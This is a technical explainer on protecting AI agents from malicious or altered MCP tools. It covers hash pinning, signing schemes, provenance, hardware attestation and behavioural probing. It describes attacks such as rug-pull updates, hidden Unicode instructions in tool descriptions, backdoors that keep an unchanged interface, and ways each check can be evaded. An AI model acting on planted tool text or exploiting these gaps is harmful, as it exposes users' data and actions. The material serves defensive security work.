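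Rechecking only the servers that changed most in the past can miss most of those that change later. Bharti ranked servers by their past changes and selected the top 5%. In a later period, this group contained only about 20% of the previously seen servers whose descriptions changed. Most of the others had no earlier change to rank them by. Comparing hashes for every server takes little compute and doesn't depend on predicting which ones will change.

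#### Code and dependencies

Shen and colleagues list several rug pulls that a definition hash can't detect, including a backdoor behind an unchanged interface and a harmful new version of a dependency. Hashing the package catches the backdoor but not the harmful dependency.

Corelight's lab server had 15 sets of dependencies in five weeks. A hash of the package alone could have matched throughout, even though a hash that included the dependencies would have changed at least 14 times.

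Refusing the tool 14 times in five weeks would make it nearly useless. It is better to prevent the changes. At approval, the client can record the exact version and hash of every dependency and have the launcher install only those. The hash comparison then confirms that the launcher did so, and mismatches become rare enough to be worth investigating.

#### Launch commands and addresses

A launch command or web address is short enough to store and compare without hashing. Comparing the command, hashed or not, would catch the kind of swap that Check Point demonstrated in Cursor.

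Environment settings are harder to cover with a hash because they often contain access tokens, which organisations replace regularly. If the client includes the tokens in the hash, every replacement will raise an alarm. If it leaves them out, it won't detect when someone swaps a token for one with broader access.

It makes sense to hash a local tool's definition, package, dependencies and launch command, but the client has only the definition and address of a remote tool.

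### Why a remote tool's code stays out of reach

A provider could send a hash of the code that runs `send_email`, so that clients could compare it with an earlier value. This would help only if the provider were honest. The client would have no way to compute the hash itself, so a provider who had changed the code could keep sending the old value.

Ameur and colleagues included such a change in a staged test with a reporting tool. After approval, the server kept the tool's schema but changed its behaviour. The change passed every rule they tried, from accepting all updates to pinning the whole definition. A script stood in for the agent, but a real model would not have changed the result, because the data the client compared had stayed the same.

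Comparing the address detects a move to another host, but not a new owner at the old address. The client could also store the public key from the server's web certificate, which would reveal some changes of owner. But many providers replace these keys routinely, so most alarms would probably be false.

Pinning a remote tool's definition is still worthwhile because it stops the provider from changing the text that steers the model or the arguments the agent may send. If `send_email` gained a field for a second recipient, the client would detect the change before the agent could use it.

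### Between checking a file and running it

Suppose the client hashes the files of `get_exchange_rate`, finds a match, and asks the launcher to start the tool. The launcher opens the files again. If another program replaces one of them between the check and the launch, the machine runs unchecked code. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

The gap may last only milliseconds, but a launcher can make it far worse by fetching dependencies again, as Corelight's did. A check just before that fetch would examine the old files, and the tool would then start with new ones.

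The client closes the gap by running exactly the bytes it hashed. It can read a small program into memory once, then hash and run that copy. For a program with many files, it can copy them all into a folder that neither the tool nor the user's other programs can write to, hash them there, and start the tool from that folder with downloads switched off. A container image, which bundles a program with its libraries, also works if the client requests the image by its hash instead of its name.

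The protected folder has to contain everything the program may load. A Python program can wait to load a library until the library is first needed, perhaps hours after the program started. Python also stores compiled copies of source files and may run those instead, so the hash has to cover the copies too, or the launcher has to ignore them.

A local server usually stays running for many calls. Python doesn't reload code it has already loaded, so changing a file has no effect until the server restarts. Hashing the files before each call therefore checks the code that the next start would load, not the code that is running. The client should check the files when it launches the server, then confirm before each call that it is still connected to the process it launched. Neither step covers code that the program downloads and runs later. Preventing that requires limiting what the tool can do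 while it runs.

Definitions have the same gap, because a client might check one tool list, then fetch a newer one and pass that to the model. To avoid this, the client should give the model the same copy that it checked. The program built by Ameur and colleagues also compares the arguments of each call with the approved schema, so if the server has since added an argument, the agent can't use it until someone approves the change.

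### What the approver saw

A hash covers the data the client received, which may differ from what the person approving the tool saw on screen. In *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (July 2026), Rashidi points out that the protocol doesn't require the two to match. In tests with servers built on each of three independently written libraries, the model could receive text that was missing from the approval view. The tests used a research client with a simulated approval view, so they don't show how often this happens in particular products.

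Pinning doesn't protect against text that the approval screen didn't show. When the user approves the definition, the client stores a hash of all of it, including the hidden text. The hash then matches before every call, and the record shows an approved and unchanged tool.

Clients have to solve this problem before they hash the definition. Rashidi recommends that approval views show exactly what the model will receive, and that clients either visibly mark characters they can't display or refuse the definition. A client could also clean the text first, but it would then have to show the cleaned text to the user, hash that same text and pass it to the model. If it cleaned only the version on the screen, the model could still receive characters the user never saw.

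### Allowing small edits

Exact hashes such as SHA-256 can't distinguish a corrected typo from a rewritten program. Kan and colleagues tested a way to accept only small changes, using TLSH, a procedure that gives similar values for similar files. The distance between two TLSH values grows as the files differ more, so a client can accept any update whose distance is below a set threshold and block the others.

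They made 43 updates to one 808-byte file. Twenty were small edits, 20 added useful functions such as text statistics or new report formats, and the last three were malicious, one for each goal in the main experiment.

| Update | Distance from the original file |
|---|---|
| All 40 legitimate updates | 1 to 221 |
| The 20 that add functions | 173 to 221 |
| Malicious: places an order | 145 |
| Malicious: sends out credentials | 156 |
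| Malicious: overwrites a research note | 233 |

At a threshold of 145, the check blocks all three malicious updates, but also 22 of the 40 legitimate ones (all 20 that add functions and two of the small edits). At a threshold of 233, the check allows all 40 legitimate updates but blocks only one malicious update, the one that overwrites the note.

No other threshold separates the malicious updates from the legitimate ones. Blocking all three malicious updates requires a threshold of 145 or lower, but accepting all 40 legitimate updates requires one above 221. Any threshold in between lets through at least one malicious update and blocks at least one legitimate one.

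The distance measures how much of a file changed, not what the change does. Adding a new report format takes more code than placing an unwanted order, so the useful update looks more suspicious than the harmful one.

Three malicious updates to one very small file are weak evidence for any threshold. But the method probably works less well on larger files, because a few added lines are a smaller share of the file. Kan and colleagues made one harmful test change in each of two real server projects, and the distances were only 9 and 3. An ordinary maintenance update to the first project, used for comparison, had a distance of 22. They also examined 18 past updates to servers published by AWS and GitHub, and one AWS update had a distance of at least 233. A threshold high enough to accept that update would also have accepted all three malicious updates.

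An attacker could also spread a harmful change over several releases. Shen and colleagues include this gradual drift in their catalogue of threats. If the client compares each release with the last one it accepted, every step can stay below the threshold while the total change grows. With exact hashes, small steps don't help the attacker, because any change gives a mismatch.

### Permission for the code that someone examined

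Under Kan and colleagues' rule, permission lapses when the examined code changes, and they extend this rule to a tool's dependencies. The drawback is that security fixes have to wait for review like any other change.

The rule works only if the client checks the same files that the reviewer read. A public repository may not match the published package, so the stored hash should come from the package the reviewer opened. Dependencies make this harder, since few reviewers would read all 69 packages on a server like Corelight's. Hashing the unread packages still keeps out any version released after the approval, but a stored hash doesn't mean that anyone examined the package.

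Ameur and colleagues propose a more lenient rule, under which permission survives an update as long as the new input schema doesn't let the agent send anything the old one ruled out. On their sample, this would have required 645 new approvals, about half as many as hashing the schema and a third as many as hashing the full definition. They acknowledge that their rule doesn't detect rewritten descriptions or changes in behaviour when the schema stays the same.

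Ameur and colleagues want to stop an update from widening what the agent may ask a tool to do, whereas Kan and colleagues' stricter rule is meant to stop unexamined code from running at all. The stricter rule is practical for `get_exchange_rate` and would catch an update like postmark-mcp's, which the more lenient rule would let through. The stricter rule can't be applied to `send_email`, but the client can still refuse either every change to the definition or only those that give the agent new options.

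## Signing tools and proving where they came from

A client that has pinned the hash of `get_exchange_rate` refuses every new version until someone approves it. The hash changes whether the update is a security fix from the developer or a fake from someone who broke into the developer's PyPI account. If the developer signs each release, the client can tell the two apart. New users can also check the signature, even though they have no earlier hash to compare the tool with.

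This works only if the client has the developer's real public key and only the developer has the private one. Most of the difficulty in a signing scheme comes from handling lost, stolen and replaced keys.

### How signing works, step by step

Suppose the developer is about to release version 8. They write down what the signature should cover, put it in canonical form, and compute the signature with their private key. The result could look like this, with the long values cut short:

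```json
{
  "signed": {
    "name": "get_exchange_rate",
    "version": 8,
    "expires": "2026-12-01",
    "definition_sha256": "4f1c...",
    "package_sha256": "7b90..."
  },
  "signature": "MEQC..."
}
```

The signature covers everything inside `signed`, including the two hashes, so it also protects the definition and the package. A field outside `signed` would not be protected.

The client also needs the developer's public key. It should get the key from a different place than the tool, because an attacker who replaces the tool could also replace a key stored with it. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025), a proposal for signed tool definitions, lists three ways to get the key. The client software can come with the keys, look them up in a trusted registry, or rely on certificate authorities, as web browsers do.

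*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a security layer for MCP in which each tool author has a "passport", a record that links their public key to a name and a web address. A trust authority signs the passport, and clients accept the passport if they already have that authority's key. Any organisation can run its own authority, so a company could vouch for the tools its staff use. Authors can also sign their own passports, but clients must give these the lowest of five trust levels.

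Before using version 8, the client makes these checks:

1. Confirm that it trusts the developer's key and that nobody has revoked it.
2. Verify the signature.
3. Hash the definition and package it received, and compare the results with the signed hashes.
4. Check that the record hasn't expired and that its version is no lower than the highest one already accepted.
5. Run exactly the files that it hashed.

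#### Replacing and revoking keys

Developers periodically replace keys as a precaution. The old key can sign a message that names the new one, so clients that trust the old key can accept the new one. This doesn't work after a theft, because the thief can sign such a message too. In MCPS, the passport for a replacement key includes a hash of the old public key. Anyone can compute that hash, so the authority has to confirm the request in another way, such as checking that the developer still controls their web address. Sharif also recommends a period in which clients accept both passports. That suits a routine replacement, but after a theft it gives the thief more time to use the stolen key.

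Revoking a key requires telling every client to stop accepting it. An MCPS authority can publish a signed list of revoked passports, which clients refresh every five minutes by default. The client must not get the list's address from the server it is checking, since a malicious server could point it to a false list. At the highest trust level, a client that can't reach the authority must refuse the tool, so an outage at the authority would block every tool at that level.

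The list contains passports, not individual definitions, so an author who signed one faulty definition would have to revoke the whole passport, which would also revoke every good definition signed with the same key.

#### Preventing a return to an older version

Version 5 of the currency tool keeps its valid signature even if version 6 fixed a serious flaw. An attacker who controls the download could offer version 5 again. A client can block this by storing the highest version it has accepted, but a new user's client has no stored version. The expiry date protects new users, provided the developer signs a fresh record for the latest version every few weeks and lets older records expire. Expiry dates also limit how long an attacker can hide an update. The Update Framework, an established design for software updates, combines version numbers and expiry dates this way.

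ETDI includes a version number in the signed tool definition, but each client's policy determines whether to allow, warn about or block an older version. In the simplified client code that Bhatt and colleagues published, if the policy lets an older version through, the client stores it as the approved version and overwrites the record of the newer one.

MCPS offers less protection. Its signature covers the tool's name, description and input schema and, optionally, the author's web address. It doesn't cover a version number or the signing date, so a server could put today's date on an old definition without invalidating the signature. A returning client would detect that the hash had changed, but it couldn't determine whether the definition was newer or older.

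### Who signs what

ETDI and MCPS sign tool definitions, while three other proposals sign different things. In *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026), a third party vouches for a whole server by signing a statement of its identity and of how sensitive the data it handles may be. The server publishes this statement, and the agent's software checks that it trusts the signer to vouch for that level of sensitivity. In *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026), the caller signs every call and the tool signs every result. In *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi et al., 2026), the user's own system signs each tool request after checking it against a policy.

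| Proposal | What the signature covers | Who signs | When the check happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatt and colleagues (ETDI) | Tool definition, with its version and permissions | The tool's provider | Before the user or model sees the tool, and after an update |
| Sharif (MCPS) | Tool definition; separately, every message | The tool's author; the sender | On each connection; for each message |
| Metere | The server's identity and permitted data | A signer that the agent's operator trusts | Before first use; in Metere's own software, again at each call |
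| Rajagopalan and Rao | Each call and each result | The caller; the tool | At each call |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | Each tool request | The user's own system | Before each call |

None of these signatures covers the tool's code. ETDI requires a new signed definition whenever a tool's functionality changes, but it relies on the provider to issue one. If a dishonest provider changes the code without changing the definition, the old signature stays valid.

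An ETDI definition can also include a hash of the technical description of the interface behind the tool. If the provider updated the hash, it would reveal a change to that interface. However, it would not reveal new code that secretly copies data, because such code can work without changing the interface.

Signed calls and results protect against forged or altered messages. A signed confirmation from `send_email` shows that the holder of the tool's key produced it, but not whether the provider kept a copy of the email. Jamshidi and colleagues sign requests that come from the user's side, so those signatures don't show whether the tool has changed.

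Metere combines the server check with a list, by name, of the tools the agent may call. The list blocks any tool the server later adds under a new name, but not a tool whose description or code changes while its name stays the same. Metere leaves those changes to a separate monitoring system.

#### Signatures and approval requests

Neither ETDI nor MCPS recommends that a client accept every correctly signed update without asking the user. ETDI asks the user to approve every new version. By default, MCPS clients should alert the user to a changed definition at the two lower levels with verified passports and reject it at the two higher ones. Users would therefore face roughly as many requests as with pinning the full definition. The signature only ensures that they are never asked about an impostor's update.

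This caution is reasonable, because a publisher's signature doesn't show that the user would agree to the change. It also means these proposals give up much of the convenience that signatures could offer over pinning.

#### The status of MCPS

Sharif's document is an individual Internet-Draft. Anyone can submit one to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, and a draft expires after six months unless its author renews it. The IETF's page for the first version, from March 2026, lists no publication stream. The latest version found is 01, dated 21 August 2026.

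That version conflicts with the current protocol. An MCPS client and server agree on their security settings during MCP's opening handshake, then both sign a hash of the handshake so that an attacker can't remove the security offer undetected. The MCP revision of 28 July removed the handshake, 24 days before Sharif's new version came out. To work with the current protocol, MCPS would need another way to agree on settings and protect that agreement. Metere's scheme is less affected because the server publishes its statement at a fixed web address.

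### What the evaluations measured

Bhatt and colleagues published code to show that ETDI is feasible. Sharif's draft reports no tests.

Metere's software passed all 48 of its tests, 20 of which simulated attacks. He also had a small language model, llama3.2, generate 27,025 different tool names meant to get past the list and 14,378 forged server statements. The software rejected all of them. This was almost certain in advance because, as Metere points out, the software accepts only exact names from the list and the model had no private key with which to forge a signature. The attack tests were more useful during development, when they showed that an earlier version didn't properly tie a statement to the server it was for.

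Metere also ran his software against Google's live Gmail server. Google publishes no signed statement for that server, so the software used a locally signed file instead of a statement from the server. The statements have no expiry date of their own, and Metere leaves revocation to future work. An old statement that permits more sensitive data could therefore still pass after the signer has issued a stricter one.

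Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system blocked every attack in 174 test cases and did not block any legitimate operation. The cases consist of 18 variants of 11 attack patterns, repeated across different agent frameworks, so they are less varied than 174 independent cases would be. The result also depends on the policies in force. A rule against reading credential files will block an attempt to read one, but the system won't stop a harmful action that every rule permits.

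The paper reports about 102 microseconds for signing and 89 for verifying, roughly 0.2 milliseconds in total. It puts the delay of a remote call at 50 to 500 milliseconds, so the time the cryptography takes is no reason to skip a check before each call.

Jamshidi and colleagues ran batches of up to 50,000 artificial requests. They also inserted invalid requests into four constructed scenarios, including a healthcare and a financial one, and their system rejected between 98.7% and 99.4% of the invalid requests. In the scenario where the signature check was supposed to catch altered requests, 0.6% got through, which is odd because a correct check would reject every request altered after signing.

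Switching off signing raised the share of invalid requests that the system accepted from 0.8% to 18.7%. Switching off the check for outdated requests reduced its detection of replayed requests (old valid requests that someone sends again) from 99.1% to 22.8%.

Only about 80% of verifications succeeded at every batch size. Jamshidi and colleagues attribute this partly to delays between revoking a key and informing the verifying software. In the largest batch, one key accounted for more than 7,400 revocation failures. Their table of settings has unfilled placeholders for the signature method and the number of repetitions, so nobody could repeat the experiment exactly. The percentages therefore deserve little weight, but the revocation problem is plausible because any scheme with revocable keys has to tell verifying software quickly when a key is revoked.

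### How ordinary packages prove their origin

`get_exchange_rate` is distributed as an ordinary Python package, so its developer can use existing package-signing systems. These can cover the tool's code, which the five MCP proposals leave out.

A developer's signature on a package shows who released it, but not whether it was built from the public source code that a reviewer may have read. In the XZ Utils attack, part of the code that activated the backdoor was in the released archive but not in the public repository. *Provenance* is verifiable evidence of who built a piece of software, from which source and by what process.

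SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for such evidence. A provenance record contains the package's hash, the repository and commit it came from, and the service that built it. SLSA defines levels of strength for the build:

- Level 1 requires only that a provenance record exists.
- Level 2 requires a hosted build service to produce and sign the record.
- Level 3 also requires the service to keep its signing secrets out of reach of the project it is building, so that a malicious build script can't forge the record.

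Sigstore, a free public signing service, lets the developer sign such records without storing a long-lived key. At each release, the build program creates a new key pair and proves its identity to Sigstore, for example with a token from GitHub that names the repository and the build script. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the new public key to that identity and lasts about ten minutes. The program signs the package, adds the signature to a public log and discards the private key. This leaves no stored key to steal, but an attacker who takes over the developer's GitHub account may be able to start a build under the same identity.

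When approving `get_exchange_rate`, the user could require that updates come from a particular repository and build script. For each new version, the client would check that the certificate names both, that the signature is valid, and that the package's hash matches the provenance record. npm has supported this kind of provenance since 2023 and PyPI since 2024.

A rule that requires a package to be built from a particular repository works only if it names the right one. A user who required a build from Postmark's own repository would have rejected every version of postmark-mcp, because Postmark hadn't published it. But if the impostor had built version 1.0.16 from public source that included the harmful line, the package would have had valid provenance, and a user who trusted the impostor's repository would have accepted it. Dependencies need their own provenance, because a record for the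 main package may cover only a small part of the code that runs.

#### Public transparency logs

A transparency log is a public list whose operator can add entries but can't remove them unnoticed. The log's software hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any old entry changes the root. To prove that the log contains a signature, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each step on the path to the root. This takes about log₂ N hashes for a log of N entries, or 20 for a million entries.

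Logging makes a signature visible, but it doesn't prevent anyone from signing a harmful package. A developer can watch the log for releases under their name that they didn't make. If clients refuse packages that aren't in the log, an attacker can't give one victim a special version without leaving a public record of it. A dishonest log operator could still show different lists to different people, so independent parties need to compare the roots they receive.

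Jamshidi and colleagues also use a log with this structure, but their log records tool requests, and the operator of the agent system keeps it. They propose sending its roots to outside auditors. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, notes that operators' own records are only as trustworthy as the operators, so this step is essential.

### Hardware attestation for remote tools

Package provenance doesn't help much with `send_email`, because the provider could show the client a valid record for one program and run another. To rule this out, the client needs evidence from something the provider doesn't control.

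Some processors can supply it through *remote attestation*. Rajagopalan and Rao distinguish this technique, which checks code through measurements, from their own "attestations", signed claims that a step in a workflow has finished. Metere's "attested" servers don't use it either. For `send_email`, it would work like this:

1. The provider runs the tool in a protected area of the processor's memory, which the machine's other software can't read or change.
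2. The processor hashes the code as it loads. The result is called a measurement.
3. The client sends a random number, so that the provider can't reuse an old answer.
4. The processor signs the measurement, the random number and a public key created inside the protected area. Its own signing key has a certificate from the chip's manufacturer.
5. The client checks the certificate and the random number, and compares the measurement with the one it stored at approval.
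6. The client encrypts the call with the public key from step 4, so that only the measured program can read it.

This would give the client something like a package hash for a remote tool. If the provider added a line that copied every email, the measurement would change. To learn what the program does, someone would also have to read its source and build it into exactly the same files, so that the measurements match. Without that, the client knows only that the code is the same as before.

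The measurement covers the code the processor loaded at the start. If the program later downloads more code or reads instructions from a database, its behaviour can change while the measurement stays the same. The email also has to leave the protected area to reach its recipient, and the provider could copy it at the next mail server if it isn't encrypted for the recipient alone.

Under the current version of MCP, any of the provider's machines can answer a request, so each would need to support attestation. The client would have to check each new connection and tie it to a measured program. It would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such protected areas.

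None of the five MCP proposals includes these steps. Jamshidi and colleagues state that their claims do not cover fully compromised systems, which would need extra measures such as remote attestation.

### When the publisher signs a harmful update

A publisher, or anyone who steals the publisher's key, can put a valid signature on a harmful update. Sharif acknowledges this and tells developers not to treat a valid signature as evidence that a tool is safe.

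The objection is serious because, in most known cases, the person who released the harmful version was entitled to release it. The table gives estimates of what would have happened if clients had required the publisher's signature.

| Case | Who made the harmful release | Likely effect of requiring a signature |
|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | The tool's own developer | None; the developer could have signed it |
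| XZ Utils | A maintainer with authority to make releases | None |
| event-stream | A maintainer who had taken over the project | A warning about a new key, unless the owner handed over the old one |
| Postman's MCP server | A worm that stole access tokens | Blocks the release, unless the worm could also use the signing key |

The signature would probably have blocked the update only in Postman's case, so the argument for signing has to rest largely on what people can do with signatures added after or alongside the publisher's own.

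One benefit of signing is accountability. A signed release is lasting evidence that the holder of a particular key approved it, and a public log prevents the publisher from quietly replacing it later. This could deter an established company, but probably not someone who signs with a throwaway account. Any publisher can also claim that a thief used the key.

Revocation can limit the damage, but only after someone discovers the problem. A client that checked for revoked keys before each call would have stopped using installed copies of postmark-mcp soon after a revocation. But Koi's report came eight days after the harmful release, so the five minutes an MCPS client waits between updates of its revocation list would have added almost nothing to the total delay.

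When a stolen key is revoked, the client also has to decide which earlier releases to keep. A thief can backdate a new signature, so the client can't rely on the date the signer gives. Entries in a public log help because they show which signatures existed before the theft.

The best protection against a dishonest publisher is a signature from someone else. A client could require signatures from both the publisher and a reviewer who has examined that exact version. Thousands of users could then rely on one review, which would make it more practical to follow Kan and colleagues' rule that permission should cover only examined code.

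Requiring a reviewer's signature as well as the publisher's would also make a stolen key less useful. Suppose, using invented rates, that a thief has a 1% chance each year of obtaining the publisher's key and the same chance of obtaining the reviewer's. If the two are independent, the chance of obtaining both in a given year is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. This calculation doesn't apply to a dishonest publisher, who already has one of the keys. In that case, the second signature helps only as far as the reviewer can detect malicious tools, and existing detectors missed many of them in Hu and colleagues' tests.

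The reviewer must also sign each version separately. At the highest MCPS level, the authority must carry out a security audit before it issues the passport, but only the author signs the tool definitions that follow. An author could pass the audit, add harmful instructions to a tool's description, and sign it under the same passport. At that level, a client that stored the original definition's hash should reject the changed one by default, but a new user's client has no stored hash and would accept it as coming from an audited author.

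Reviews take time and money, and a security fix would have to wait for the second signature. For `get_exchange_rate`, reviewers can read the package they sign. For `send_email`, they could sign the definition or inspect the provider's code once, but without remote attestation their signature couldn't show that the provider was still running that code at the agent's next call.

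## Testing a tool against recorded responses

A client can check whether a tool's behaviour has changed by calling it with inputs used before and comparing the new answers with the recorded ones. This works even if the client can't inspect the tool's code, and it tests how the tool behaves, which neither a hash nor a signature shows.

Software testers have long compared programs this way. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, preprint) adapts the method to agent tools and calculates how many test calls, or *probes*, the client needs for a given level of confidence.

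### Recording answers and asking again

The client carries out the first three steps at approval, while the user trusts the tool, and the last three before later use:

1. Generate test inputs that fit the tool's input schema, including extreme values, every option in a fixed list, and calls with and without the optional arguments.
2. Send them to the tool, and remove details from the responses that change every time, such as timestamps and request numbers.
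3. Store the inputs and the cleaned responses where the tool can't read or change them.
4. Pick a secret random subset of the stored inputs and send them again.
5. Clean the new responses and measure how far they are from the stored ones.
6. Accept the tool if the distance is small enough. Otherwise abstain, which means not using the tool until a person or another check has settled the matter.

Probes for `get_exchange_rate` should use past dates. The yen value of a euro on 3 March 2025 shouldn't change, so a different answer next month means that the tool, a library or the rates service has changed. A probe that used today's date would raise an alarm almost every day. However, a replacement tool that falsified only current rates would pass every probe that used a past date.

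The cleaning step can also hide changes. Chen and colleagues delete any field with one of twelve names, including `id`, `date` and `timestamp`. In one of their tests, 40 altered tools looked identical to the originals only because every alteration was in a deleted field.

### Measuring the distance

Suppose `get_exchange_rate` returns a record with four fields: two currency codes, the rate, and the name of the source. After an update, the rate is wrong but the other three fields are unchanged. An exact comparison gives a distance of 1 for any difference, while a tolerant comparison gives the share of the answer that differs, which here is 0.25.

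The tolerant measure in ProbeID assigns a single value a distance of 0 if it matches and 1 if it doesn't. The distance for a record or list is the average over its parts, with a missing part counting as 1. The measure also compares whether the call succeeded and, where the client can observe it, how the call changed stored data. If the distances for the response content, the call's success and the change to stored data are *a*, *b* and *c*, the combined distance is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*). In the example, where only the content differs, this is still 0.25, whereas a simple average of the three distances would be 0.08.

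A tool's distance from its record is the average distance over all the probes. Even an unchanged tool can have a distance above zero if its answers vary between identical calls. The *margin* γ is the expected distance of a changed tool minus the expected distance of the genuine one. If the genuine tool always repeats its answers and a replacement falsifies the rate for half the inputs, γ is 0.5 under exact comparison and 0.125 under tolerant comparison. If no probe can trigger the change, γ is zero.

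### Picking the genuine tool from nine copies

Suppose an agent searches a registry for the currency tool and finds nine entries with identical descriptions, one genuine and eight impostors. The client sends the same probes to all nine and picks the one with the smallest average distance from the record. Chen and colleagues prove that this choice is correct with probability at least 1 − δ if

m > (2/γ²) × ln(2(n + k)/δ)

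- *m* is the number of random probes sent to each candidate.
- *γ* is the margin between the genuine tool and the closest impostor.
- *n + k* is the maximum number of candidates: the *n* tools originally in the registry plus *k* impostors.
- *δ* is the highest acceptable probability of a wrong choice.
- *ln* is the natural logarithm.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, by which the average of *m* independent values between 0 and 1 differs from its expected value by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2mε²). If every candidate's measured distance is within γ/2 of its expected value, the genuine tool must have the smallest measured distance. Setting ε to γ/2 and adding the bounds for all the candidates gives 2(n + k)e^(−mγ²/2). The formula gives an *m* large enough to keep this total below δ.

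With nine candidates and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln(360), or about 5.89. The client multiplies this by 8 at γ = 0.5 and by 50 at γ = 0.2, so it needs 48 and 295 probes respectively. Halving the margin quadruples the number of probes, but increasing the candidates from nine to 90 at γ = 0.2 only raises it from 295 to 410. Every candidate receives every probe, so 48 probes for nine candidates means 432 calls.

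The client can also abstain when the two nearest candidates are too close together. This keeps the probability of choosing wrongly below δ even if the client doesn't know the margin, as long as the genuine tool is among the candidates. To be equally sure of making a choice at all, the client needs about four times as many probes, or 189 at γ = 0.5.

### One installed tool that may have changed

Most users have only one `get_exchange_rate`, rather than nine copies to choose from, and it may have changed since they approved it. If it has, the genuine tool is no longer among the candidates, so the formula above doesn't apply. The client can only compare the tool's responses with the recorded ones and refuse the tool if they differ by more than some threshold.

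In an appendix, Chen and colleagues set this threshold at *s* + ε. Here *s* is the tool's distance from itself, measured by repeating the probes at approval, and ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)). An unchanged tool passes with probability at least 1 − δ, and the client refuses a changed tool with at least the same probability if the margin is above 2ε. For a tool that always repeats its answers, with δ = 0.05, this gives:

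| Probes | Largest distance accepted | Margin above which refusal is at least 95% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| 32 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 128 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 512 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

With a single probe, the threshold is 1.36. The distance can't exceed 1, so the tool passes whatever it answers.

Changes that affect few inputs are harder to find. A change that affects a fraction φ of inputs shows up in at least one of *m* random probes with probability 1 − (1 − φ)^m. If a change affects one input in twenty, 32 probes have a 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%, chance of detecting it, and 59 probes have a 95% chance. If it affects one input in a thousand, 32 probes have only a 3% chance.

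The client can accept a changed tool even when some of its responses differ from the recorded ones. With 32 probes and exact comparison, the threshold of 0.24 allows seven mismatches, while a change to one input in twenty causes fewer than two on average, so the client would almost always accept it. In a test whose rules Chen and colleagues fixed in advance, the client accepted such a change on 14 of 22 local tools even after 512 probes.

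This tolerance is unnecessary for a tool that always repeats its answers, because a single mismatch proves that something has changed. Chen and colleagues later added stricter tests, one of which in effect refuses such a tool at the first mismatch. With all 512 probes, the stricter tests also caught the changes on those 14 tools. However, they refused more harmless updates, and Chen and colleagues added them after seeing the earlier results.

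### What the probes caught

The first benchmark used 402 tools with recorded answers and impostors that copied the tools' descriptions. With eight impostors per tool, ProbeID identified the genuine tool 95.6% of the time, while methods that used only the descriptions were right 11% of the time, no better than chance. The test was easy because the impostors altered every value in their answers or dropped a field. In a similar run with four impostors, a crude check of each answer's type and length was right 92.7% of the time.

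A more informative test used 77 tools from four servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. The researchers replaced the servers with altered versions under the same names. Ten of the altered tools gave an agent wrong values, and the recorded probes could reveal the change in eight of them. The table shows how often the client accepted these eight tools, over 1,000 random selections of probes per tool.

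| Probes | Exact comparison | Tolerant comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15.4% | 80.7% |
| 32 | 0.6% | 75.0% |
| 64 | 0% | 55.2% |
| 128 | 0% | 13.5% |
| 512 | 0% | 0% |

Exact comparison did much better because an altered unit converter changed only one of several fields. The margin γ was 0.65 to 0.88 under exact comparison but 0.13 to 0.18 under tolerant comparison. The number of probes grows with 1/γ², so a margin four to five times smaller requires 16 to 25 times as many probes. No unaltered tool was refused under either comparison in this test.

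The 15.4% at eight probes comes mostly from the generous threshold, which allows three mismatches. An altered rounding tool gave wrong answers to 46.5% of the recorded probes and still passed 46% of the time. The exact test accepted only 0.4% of the altered tools at eight probes.

#### Checking tools during an agent's work

Chen and colleagues also ran an agent on 16 tasks from MCP-Bench, a public benchmark for agents that use MCP servers. They repeated the agent's calls on the genuine servers to find which values were wrong, and counted a task as tainted if the agent had received any wrong value.

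With the altered tools and no check, 15 of the 16 tasks were tainted. When the client first tested each tool with up to 512 probes under tolerant comparison, nine tasks were tainted. Wrong answers fell from 93 in 1,476 comparable calls to 20 in 1,159, and the client refused another 102 calls. It refused none when the servers were genuine. Two more runs of each condition gave the same numbers of tainted tasks.

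Exact comparison with 32 probes left eight tainted tasks in a single run. A difference of one task means little, but this version used 8,412 probe calls instead of 126,428. That was still about seven probes for every call the agent made for its own work. Recording the answers beforehand took 76,174 calls, and measuring the tools' variation for exact comparison took another 76,174.

The benchmark rated every task a success, with or without the altered tools. The same language model, Qwen2.5-32B, did the tasks and judged them. Someone who monitored only task completion would have missed the wrong values.

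Probing takes little time if the tool is fast. A full check took 0.66 seconds on local tools, but about 4.2 minutes on tools that used a slow public weather service. The client can save time by examining answers as they arrive and stopping once the result is clear. With this method, the client refused completely altered local tools after eight probes on average.

### Changes that no probe reached

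Two tools accounted for all 20 wrong answers that got past the full check. One, `determinant`, does a calculation on a matrix the agent stored earlier under a name. The generated probes used invented names, so the genuine and altered versions both replied that no such matrix existed. The other, `convert_batch`, takes a list of unit conversions. The generator produced only seven different inputs for it, and none involved an altered conversion.

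Both altered tools had a distance of exactly zero, so more probes of the same kind would not have helped. A better probe for `determinant` could store a known matrix first and then ask for the result. For `convert_batch`, someone who understands the tool could write a request for each type of unit.

Schema-based probes would also miss a well-hidden backdoor. Chen and colleagues detected a replacement tool that returned protected data for any access token, because the genuine tool rejected invalid tokens. They acknowledge that a replacement that accepted only one extra token, known to the attacker, would pass every probe.

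*SilentProbe* (2026), a study of commercial services that agents use as tools, offers a more systematic way to choose inputs. It varies one argument at a time and compares the results with a base call. For `get_exchange_rate`, the client could make these calls:

1. Ask for the euro–yen rate without a date, twice.
2. Ask for the rate on 3 March 2025.
3. Ask again with the same date written as 03/03/2025.

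If the third answer matches the first instead of the second, the tool has ignored the date and returned today's rate without reporting an error. The study used this method to find existing faults, but a client could also record the outcome when the tool is approved and check later whether it has changed. Random probes with correctly written dates would not test this case.

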